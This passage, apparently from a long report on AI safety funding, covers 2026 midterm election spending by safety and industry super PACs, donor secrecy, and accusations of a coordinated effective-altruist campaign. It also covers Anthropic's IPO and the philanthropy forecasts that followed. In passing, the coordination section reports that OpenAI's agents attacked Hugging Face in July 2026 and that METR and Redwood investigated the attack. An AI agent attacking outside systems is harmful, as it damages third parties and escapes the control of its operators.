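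Omidyar was already funding AI work of its own. In 2025 it joined other foundations in Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment. The Associated Press's Pollard reported that the partners would pool their money in 2026 in a fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors would manage. Some of that money could reach groups in the coalition, but the foundations committed it to curb AI developers' influence and may not pay for work on human extinction. So far the coalition has added many more organisations that cooperate with the institute than people who pay for AI safety.

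### Whose movement is it?

David Sacks, the White House adviser, blamed "propaganda money" for public fear of AI, and Fortune (2025) traced most of the money he meant to effective altruists. A report by the Bull Moose Project went further, placing the institute in a donor network centred on Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, called the New York Post's story about that report deceptive. The accounts support this criticism, since Coefficient can't have given the institute more than about $37,000 in 2025. Kindora also lists a $161,865 grant in the opposite direction, from the institute to Good Ventures, for an AI fellowship programme.

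A more serious criticism is that one man's windfall pays for a campaign that claims to speak for humanity. In March 2026 Buterin himself said that his donation did not mean he agreed with the institute's political work, and warned that large political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. He had given the money without conditions, so he could not control how the institute used it.

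The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions. Its five-member board and staff decide its positions using research and consultations, and it refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The dispute with Buterin makes it easy to believe that he has no role. But if the main donor can't influence the institute and hardly anyone else gives it money, its leaders answer to almost nobody. The institute says Tallinn, who has been on the board from the start, is the one exception to its rule that donors have no influence. He has invested in Anthropic, but the institute has still campaigned for a ban on what the company is trying to build.

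The other common criticism, from people who share the institute's fears, is that its campaign is too broad. Its home page now promises to fight "for a human future", and its advertisements are about childhood and work. A politician could respond with child safety rules and labels on AI-generated images, satisfy many of the campaign's supporters, and do nothing about superintelligence. The allies also want different things. In the institute's press release on the declaration, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". A teachers' union probably signed for other reasons, and the alliance may split when its members have to choose between a law on jobs and a law on dangerous capabilities.

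Tegmark presents the breadth as an achievement, and told AFP that the declaration was the first clear alternative to the current race with the support of such a broad coalition. The institute still makes its most radical demand separately, in the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition and mentions possible human extinction in its preamble. ControlAI and PauseAI, two of the groups most worried about catastrophe, both signed the declaration, so they evidently did not think it weakened their case.

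The criticism applies better to the advertising than to the statements. Signers of the superintelligence statement knew what it asked for, but people who saw only the television advertisements could easily have concluded that the institute was worried about chatbots and jobs. That will matter if the institute later asks those viewers to support limits on the most powerful systems, because it will have to make an argument that the advertisements left out, to people who may have agreed with the institute for a different reason.

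## Election spending on AI safety in the 2026 midterms

The Future of Life Institute ran its "Protect What's Human" advertisements in states with upcoming Senate elections, but as a charity it could not support candidates. Other people who feared advanced AI could, and spent tens of millions of dollars on the congressional elections of November 2026. Many gave because an opposing group had started spending first.

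### Leading the Future

Allies of the AI industry launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It supports light regulation under a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* traced $50 million of the pledges to the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $50 million to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

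The model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its method as raising a very large fund, punishing candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and giving money to allies in both parties. The threat matters more than any one race, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose under millions of dollars of hostile advertising has a reason to avoid the subject.

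Pledges were well above reported income. In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC's filings show receipts of about $76 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The super PAC passed $47 million of that to other committees, including Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Adding these transfers to the committees' advertising spending would count the same money twice.

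Its first advertisements appeared in December 2025. One promoted a Texas Republican without mentioning AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The other attacked Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The advertisement said groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were backing him. Popular Information called this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest.

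Leading the Future also prompted donations to its opponents. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the safety side to counteract the industry's political spending. "The OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular," he said in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (a16z is short for Andreessen Horowitz).

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

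Brad Carson, the Democrat who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First Action in November 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It is a 501(c)(4), so it can keep its donors' names private. It works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports candidates from either party.

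Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that vast resources had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side. The company wanted controls on chip exports and transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models, and it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

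That condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertising, but if the money pays for staff and public education, other donors' gifts can go to elections. The law bars Public First Action from making elections its primary activity, so the $40 million also raises the amount it can spend on them.

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied a quarter of that total. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the company's share as half, apparently by comparing its gifts up to July with the 30 June total.

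Most of the other donors are anonymous. Transformer found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic's money could not go to the super PACs, so this came from donors whose names are not public. That is an early count, and the true figure is probably much higher. The Public First super PAC, which names its donors, had taken in only $4.9 million by the end of September, while Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million on a single race in June. Some donors may have given to Jobs and Democracy directly, but Public First Action is the most likely source of most of that money.

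### What Anthropic's staff gave

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May 2026. Five other Anthropic employees gave a combined total of more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic's condition on its corporate gifts does not apply to these donations, which can pay for advertisements for or against candidates. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that the company itself has put no money into elections.

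AI company employees also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. Donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, so there were only about 70 of them. OpenAI staff gave more than $300,000 in 162 donations. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, received more than $110,000.

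A dollar given directly to a candidate is usually worth more to them than a dollar of super PAC spending, because the candidate controls it and can spend it on staff or rallies. A super PAC cannot coordinate with the campaign, and its advertisements can embarrass the candidate they are meant to help. But an individual may give a candidate only $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and many of the Anthropic donors gave the maximum.

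Employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours also gave to Bores and Wiener. Transformer discloses that its main donor is Coefficient, so Transformer is not neutral about these gifts, but anyone can check the amounts against federal filings.

### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Guardrails Alliance was one of two groups that joined later. Shaunna Thomas founded the super PAC, which launched in June 2026 to counter industry groups like Leading the Future. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and had just announced $1.65 million in new donations.

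Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation co-founded by Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, wants limits on both AI and data centres. It spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who called for more regulation, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). That included $2.5 million of advertising against Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, which Gold reported in October in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026).

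It is debatable whether this is AI safety money. Flaherty and Ganapathy want Democrats to win elections and think AI regulation will help. Public First wants AI regulation and supports candidates of either party to get it. The two groups can buy similar advertisements in the same state, but they would back different candidates if a Republican offered the better AI bill.

### How much each side spent

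The published totals differ by tens of millions of dollars because they cover different dates, groups and kinds of spending.

| Source of the count | Period | AI safety groups | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, from federal filings | To 20 October | $39.0 million | About $34 million |
| Hashim and Irwin | To mid-October | Not stated | $28.4 million |
| NDTV Profit | After the election | More than $63 million, Public First alone, by its own count | At least $54 million |
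| Tech Influence Watch | Whole cycle | $79 million for both sides together | Included in the $79 million |

*AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, published by UA.News, summarizes CNBC's figures, which are the best basis for a comparison because CNBC counted both sides' spending the same way. Safety groups spent $32.1 million in primaries and $6.9 million in general elections, while Leading the Future spent about $26 million in primaries and $8 million in general elections. The safety side therefore spent roughly 15% more in total, although its opponents had begun with far more money.

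NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the larger totals. Some of the difference is spending on state offices, which a count of House and Senate races leaves out. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race. Public First reported its own figure, and outsiders cannot see everything it includes.

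Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million in spending across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). This was modest by the standards of the 2026 elections, in which Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

The safety side's election spending was very large by the standards of the field. The best guess for all direct advocacy in 2025 was about $20 million a year, and CNBC's count of the safety side's election spending is nearly twice that. Jobs and Democracy spent about as much on one House primary as the Center for AI Policy would have needed to operate for nine years on its minimum budget.

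### The New York 12th district

The largest fight was in Manhattan, where Bores sought the Democratic nomination for an open House seat. Think Big spent about $8 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him. Spending totaled more than $29 million when other AI and tech groups were included, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). In June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly, 35% to 39%.

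Leading the Future chose the author of a prominent AI law as its first target and promised its donors that he would be defeated, and he lost. The safety side spent $15 million on the race, more than it spent anywhere else, and that money looks wasted.

Safety advocates see the race differently, arguing that Leading the Future's attack made Bores famous and brought him donors. He had polled in single digits before the attack, according to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The seat did not go to an opponent of the cause, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

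This is plausible, but it comes from people who had just lost. Any rise in Bores' support could have come from the hostile advertisements, the friendly ones, which cost nearly twice as much, or the ordinary growth of a new candidate's name recognition. His allies' spending also led his opponents to accuse him of depending on billionaires. His four-point defeat doesn't show whether he would have done better or worse if neither side had spent money on the race.

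The clearer effects came afterwards, among donors. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million because OpenAI employees objected strongly to his role. Ron Conway, the main Democratic donor to Leading the Future's network, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter.

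### The results in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the count. The safety side's most valuable winners were Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Each had led one of the country's most far-reaching state AI bills, and few members of Congress know the subject as well. Public First had given $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Its other winning candidates included Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and narrowly won her primary with $1.6 million in support from the group.

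Public First did worse with Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, Defending Our Values spent nearly $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing one of his rivals for the nomination. Singer became the Republican candidate and lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported.

Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and Montana Republican Aaron Flint, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Husted, one of Tomorrow Together's targets, lost his Senate seat to Democrat Sherrod Brown.

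Leading the Future's worst result was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC that favours data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

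### Why the victories do not show that the spending worked

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% to 59%), but many of its candidates held safe seats, and a group can improve its record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The success rates are therefore weak evidence that the spending persuaded voters. A better test would compare supported candidates with similar candidates who received nothing, but nobody appears to have published one.

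Safety groups also benefited from a backlash against AI that they did little to create. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, Stan reported. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped Democrats win important races. The people who voted this way worried about electricity bills, land, water and jobs rather than catastrophic risk, and most of them would have voted the same way if Public First had never existed.

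The national swing would have produced many of the same results anyway. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall*. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main Republican committee for Senate races, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its most expensive contests. If that much money could not overcome the swing, a few million dollars from an AI group probably did not decide many races. Public First also had better results among Democrats than Republicans, which fits the swing.

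Primaries, and general elections between two candidates of the same party, are more informative because the swing favours neither side. Foushee won narrowly with Public First's help. Gomez lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 to support. Bores lost despite a large advantage in spending. Three races with such different candidates are too few to establish a general rule, but they don't suggest that the side with more money always wins.

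Spending may also change what legislators do in office, but the industry has had poor results with this so far. Donalds endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent $2 million on him. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear their voters on this subject more than pro-AI spending.

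Leading the Future can succeed by stopping bills, and its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Safety groups have to find those votes and also avoid a presidential veto. A few dozen grateful members of Congress who slow things down may be worth more to the industry than ten new supporters of regulation are to Public First, so Leading the Future may have done better than the headlines suggested.

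### Secrecy in a movement that demands transparency

Transformer criticized Public First Action for hiding the names of its election donors while listing "Accountability and Transparency" as its leading AI policy issue. The criticism carries some weight because Transformer and many of the disclosed donors belong to the same small community. Transformer added that Leading the Future, whatever its aims, had named the donors to its super PACs.

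Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, answered that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is both standard and legal. Another reply is that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes, because an AI company's safety tests may reveal a danger to everyone, while a donor list mainly helps voters judge who is trying to influence them. Some donors may also have good reasons for privacy. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin, the White House was attacking the movement, and an employee of a rival company might fear losing their job.

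The industry has disclosure problems too. Leading the Future funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue advertisements and can hide its own donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Still, voters know who paid for Leading the Future, but not who paid for most of Public First's campaigning.

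The replies explain why individual donors prefer anonymity, but that anonymity still harms the movement. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report from a group that wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and treated Anthropic's gifts as part of the same effort as Brockman's. Public First could answer that most of its money came from people who want stricter control of AI companies, but it cannot prove this without naming them. Without the names, outsiders also cannot tell how much of the money came from Anthropic's employees, who own part of a company that the proposed rules would affect.

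### The charge of a coordinated campaign

White House adviser David Sacks says organisations tied to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules. In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a reference to its work on animal welfare, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult".

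The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, made the most detailed version of the charge. It described a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, and based this on events after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By its account, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, supported the organisers. In August METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the attack. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei then published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate on a slower pace.

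Several of the Review's claims can be compared with other evidence.

| The Review's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is the main funder of Public First | Anthropic had supplied a quarter of the money by June 2026 and barred the use of its gifts in elections |
| Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark leads the institute; Tallinn is one of several co-founders and a board member |
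| Two congressmen who introduced AI bills had accepted donations from Anthropic | Companies may not give to federal candidates, so such lists add up gifts from employees and company PACs |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute have funded Encode | Correct |
| Coefficient Giving is one of Redwood's largest donors | Correct |

The shared funding is real and large. Much of the rest of the case consists of marriages, former jobs, old friendships and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. These show that the people involved know one another and hold similar views, but not that anyone gave instructions.

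The claim about Coxon comes closest to evidence of planning. The Review reported that The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, and that Calvin was among the first to repost the announcement. If so, Coxon had arranged his publicity in advance and friends may have known about it, but people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first. The Review offers no evidence that a funder paid for or directed the resignation.

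The sequence of events also depended on people outside the network. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist to help investigate it. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, by the Review's own account, and neither has an obvious reason to serve effective altruism. An alarming incident is an easier explanation for a sudden agreement among rivals than a conspiracy that included all of them.

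Leaders of effective altruist organisations replied that no one is in charge of the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He added that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years. This reply answers the accusation of central command, but it does less to answer the milder complaint that a few donors pay for many of the organisations that appear in the news as independent voices, because a movement without a leader can still have only a few funders.

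### Whether quiet work still avoids the fight

Events in autumn 2026 partly confirm the fear that loud campaigning harms the experts whom cautious funders support. Attacks on METR and Redwood, which do technical research, intensified after a mass letter, a public resignation and tens of millions of dollars of election spending. Both organisations were harmed by publicity that others had sought.

Critics chose their targets for their funding and personal ties, not their tactics. The Review listed METR because of its founder's past in effective altruism, and Redwood partly because of Coefficient's grants. Avoiding advertisements would not have kept either off the list. The attacks also began before the public campaign spending. Politico examined Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows in 2023, and Leading the Future tried to tie Bores to Bankman-Fried in December 2025, when Public First was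 only weeks old. Quiet work can also attract public attention without a campaign. METR and Redwood's report was careful technical research, and it drew attention because of what OpenAI's agents had done.

The evidence therefore weakens the belief that funders can protect their experts by refusing to pay for campaigns. Refusing may still reduce the number of attacks, and nobody knows what would have happened that autumn without the election spending. But funders can no longer assume that quiet grants carry no political risk, and that assumption was one of the main reasons for preferring them.

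The parties' positions on AI shifted for reasons that AI safety donors did not control. Public First spent money on Republican candidates partly to keep the subject bipartisan, and several of them lost. Flaherty said that voters did not know which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, but that Trump's opposition to regulation had since given Democrats the lead. Tomorrow Together has put $1.1 million into research on how Democrats should talk about AI before the 2028 presidential election. Some Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have moved away from Trump's position, and the Democratic data analyst David Shor says that voters in both parties favour regulation. Republican officials now have to decide whether to support regulation, while Democratic strategists want them to oppose it.

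## New wealth from AI companies and where its owners give

When Anthropic employees gave to congressional candidates in early 2026, most of their wealth was in shares they could not freely sell. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

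Reports of Anthropic's value range from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), a price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes stock options and other shares owed to staff. The $2 trillion figure in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) is based on the first day's trading, which opened at $111.50.

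Some staff had sold shares earlier. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company was then worth $61.5 billion, about 4% of its fully diluted value at the offer price.

### What the founders, staff and company have pledged

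Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. That implies an average holding of about $20 billion. Anthropic has also dedicated 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones.

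| Source | Basis | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | Nearly 850 million shares | $71 billion |
| Company match | More than 550 million shares in reserve | $46 billion |
| Employees' own pledges | TechCrunch's estimate, adjusted to the offer price | $20 billion |
| Total | | $249 billion |

The last two pledges are the least certain. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Both estimates assume a share price near $95. If the estimates are right, about two-thirds of the employees' pledges came from people who qualify for the three-to-one match. The founders' and employees' pledges may overlap, and all of the money depends on people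 keeping their promises.

The match gives employees a strong reason to choose charities over lobbying groups. If an employee with the better terms gives $1 million of shares to a charity, the charity receives $4 million. The scheme covers charitable causes, so a gift to a super PAC or lobbying group would presumably not be matched. Anthropic also works with companies that run donor-advised funds, such as Daffy. Those funds cannot give to super PACs, and it is doubtful whether they can pay for lobbying. Anthropic's staff may want to spend on politics, but most of the incentives favour research and education.

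Owners also cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most holders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. The co-founders must wait up to a year. Vael Gates had asked donors to fund grassroots groups within weeks, but many of the richest potential donors could not yet sell or give away most of their shares.

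A foundation holds most of OpenAI's philanthropic wealth and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. OpenAI let current and former staff donate vested shares in November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months that frustrated many of them, as Storyboard18 reported in *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Some early employees can now give millions. OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026, but it was still private when Anthropic's shares began trading.

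### Where the $40 billion forecast comes from

Alexander Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year in new American giving restates a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May 2026, Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. She assumed that they would spend 10% of it each year, which gives $37 billion. Berger rounded the assets up to about $400 billion. He gave Smith the $40 billion figure in September, after Smith asked him to suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic both completed their stock market listings that year.

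Berger had given a fuller account in July, when he debated Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has long criticised large-scale philanthropy. Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient helps to fund, published the transcript as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger called both the valuations and the 10% rate highly uncertain. He said $40 billion would add roughly 7% to the $600 billion or so that Americans already give each year, and was about the size of the US government's 2025 cuts to foreign aid.

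Small changes to the assumptions change the answer a great deal.

| Assumption | Assets | Share spent each year | Annual giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff's model | $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| Berger's version | $400 billion | 10% | $40 billion |
| The OpenAI Foundation has half the assets and spends 5% | $400 billion | 7.5% | $30 billion |
| Donors give at the usual rate for rich people, according to Reich | $400 billion | 1–1.5% | $4–6 billion |
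| AI valuations fall by 80% | $80 billion | 10% | $8 billion |

The third row reflects Berger's guess that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become a private foundation, which must pay out only 5% a year. Ransohoff thought the total could instead approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

Reich cited donor-advised funds as a reason to doubt that donors would spend so quickly. Donors get the whole tax benefit when they pay in, no law sets a deadline for paying out, and the sponsor earns fees on whatever stays in the account. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts, so the average could combine people who empty their accounts within a few years with people who leave the money there for life. Young engineers with demanding jobs could easily end up in the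 second group. But Reich also thought the forecast might be too low, because people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years should want to give now, while their money can still help.

The forecast also doesn't show how much would go to AI safety. Berger expected new donors to defer to organisations like his own in "well under 50 percent" of cases. If AI safety got a twentieth of the $40 billion, it would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expected to commit to AI in 2026.

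### What the new donors have funded so far

Political donations are the best-documented use of AI employees' money, because candidates and super PACs must name their donors. Amodei and five colleagues gave more than $3 million to super PACs, and Anthropic's staff favoured candidates who had written AI safety laws. These donations are tiny compared with the pledges, and because they came before the listing, they may not reliably predict how the same people will give when they are much richer.

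Anthropic itself has made larger gifts, mostly for other purposes. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. According to The Next Web, the company has also committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. It gave San Francisco $50 million. The $40 million for Public First Action is its only known large gift to AI safety advocacy.

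Named gifts from AI company employees to research groups and policy institutes are hard to find, because charities need not publish their donors and Longview does not publish most of its grants. The AI shareholders with the longest public records of giving are Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Both made fortunes elsewhere first, so their giving is weak evidence of what a young engineer at Anthropic will fund.

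The evidence on grassroots groups is even thinner. Pull the Plug says that an anonymous AI industry worker has supported it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, has pledged to donate his equity.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has met a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. These reports give little indication of how the money would be divided between research and campaigning.

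### Lightcone Commons and other advisers

Most new donors have full-time jobs and little experience of giving away large sums, so someone else will have to help them choose. Reich, a critic of big foundations, argued for organisations that pool donors' money. He said rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and employ few staff. He thought they could usually do only two of the three unless they handed the money to an organisation like Coefficient, which now has 180 staff.

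Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, opened Lightcone Commons in 2026 as a platform for people giving at least $100,000 a year. It uses a version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, but with many donors in place of Jaan Tallinn. Donors can read every application and almost every evaluation before committing any money. They can follow evaluators, fund groups directly or bring in their own evaluators, and they can leave at any time. Evaluators may recommend groups that never applied.

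The platform also tries to stop donors from waiting for one another. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, points out that investors want to buy into a good company early because they get more of it for each dollar. A charity donor who waits may find that someone else has paid, and can then spend the money on something only they care about. Lightcone Commons therefore splits the cost of a shared choice in proportion to what each donor gives in the round. If one donor gives $8 million and another gives $2 million, and both want a policy institute to get $500,000, they pay $400,000 and $100,000. If only the smaller donor wants to support a protest group, that donor pays the full amount.

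Lightcone Commons suits unpopular applicants, since they need only one donor and one sympathetic evaluator. But its fees could discourage evaluators from backing campaigns that donors find embarrassing. Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators, in proportion to the money donors entrust to each. An evaluator who backs such campaigns may therefore earn less. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), an evaluator in the first round, expected that round to make about $20 million in grants, which would bring in about $1 million in fees. The round has finished, and the next should end in January 2027, before most Anthropic staff can sell the bulk of their shares.

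One option for smaller donors is grantmaking.ai, a public database where people share their opinions of AI safety projects. In July 2026 it opened a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*.

### The argument over how fast to spend

The Effective Altruism Forum holds a Funding Strategy Week each November, when people post about how and where to give. *Funding Strategy Week (2025)* (EA Forum, 2025) reported that organisations posting during the previous year's giving season had raised between $130,000 and $150,000 as a result. In 2026 participants had to think about billions of dollars. Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, contributed *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), which contains questions he had written in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy and comments from about five people who knew the field.

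Berger wants donors who can already spend to do so quickly. He argued in July that the new money may fill the best gaps when it arrives, so a dollar does more good now. He also wanted to build organisations that could use the later money well. Coefficient's Project Tailwind applies this reasoning to new AI safety groups. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for a team with a strong record. The offer covers technical work and the infrastructure around it, so a new lobbying group would need other funding.

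The shortage of people who can judge grants is a reason to give more slowly. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average, and at $4 billion, for at least $67 million. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". One answer is to hire more grantmakers, as Hazell wanted, but new ones need time to learn which groups are effective.

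Political donors are short of groups to fund. In *The Flood*, an essay from before the listing, Leicht argued that Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations and that most used the same narrow set of tactics. New donors would have to give those groups more than they could use or hold back. He feared that too much visible money from one source would provoke opponents, and noted that heavy spending by industry had already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI. He wanted donors to build a wider range of groups that could reach candidates of both parties before the 2028 presidential election.

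Leicht's diagnosis resembles Green-Lowe's complaint about orphaned policies, but his worry about backlash is closer to Levin's. His essay is useful to donors who want more advocacy but distrust the organisations that already do it. It is less useful to anyone who thinks there is little time to act, since a new group with ties to both parties takes years to build.

### Advice for donors who do not want to choose alone

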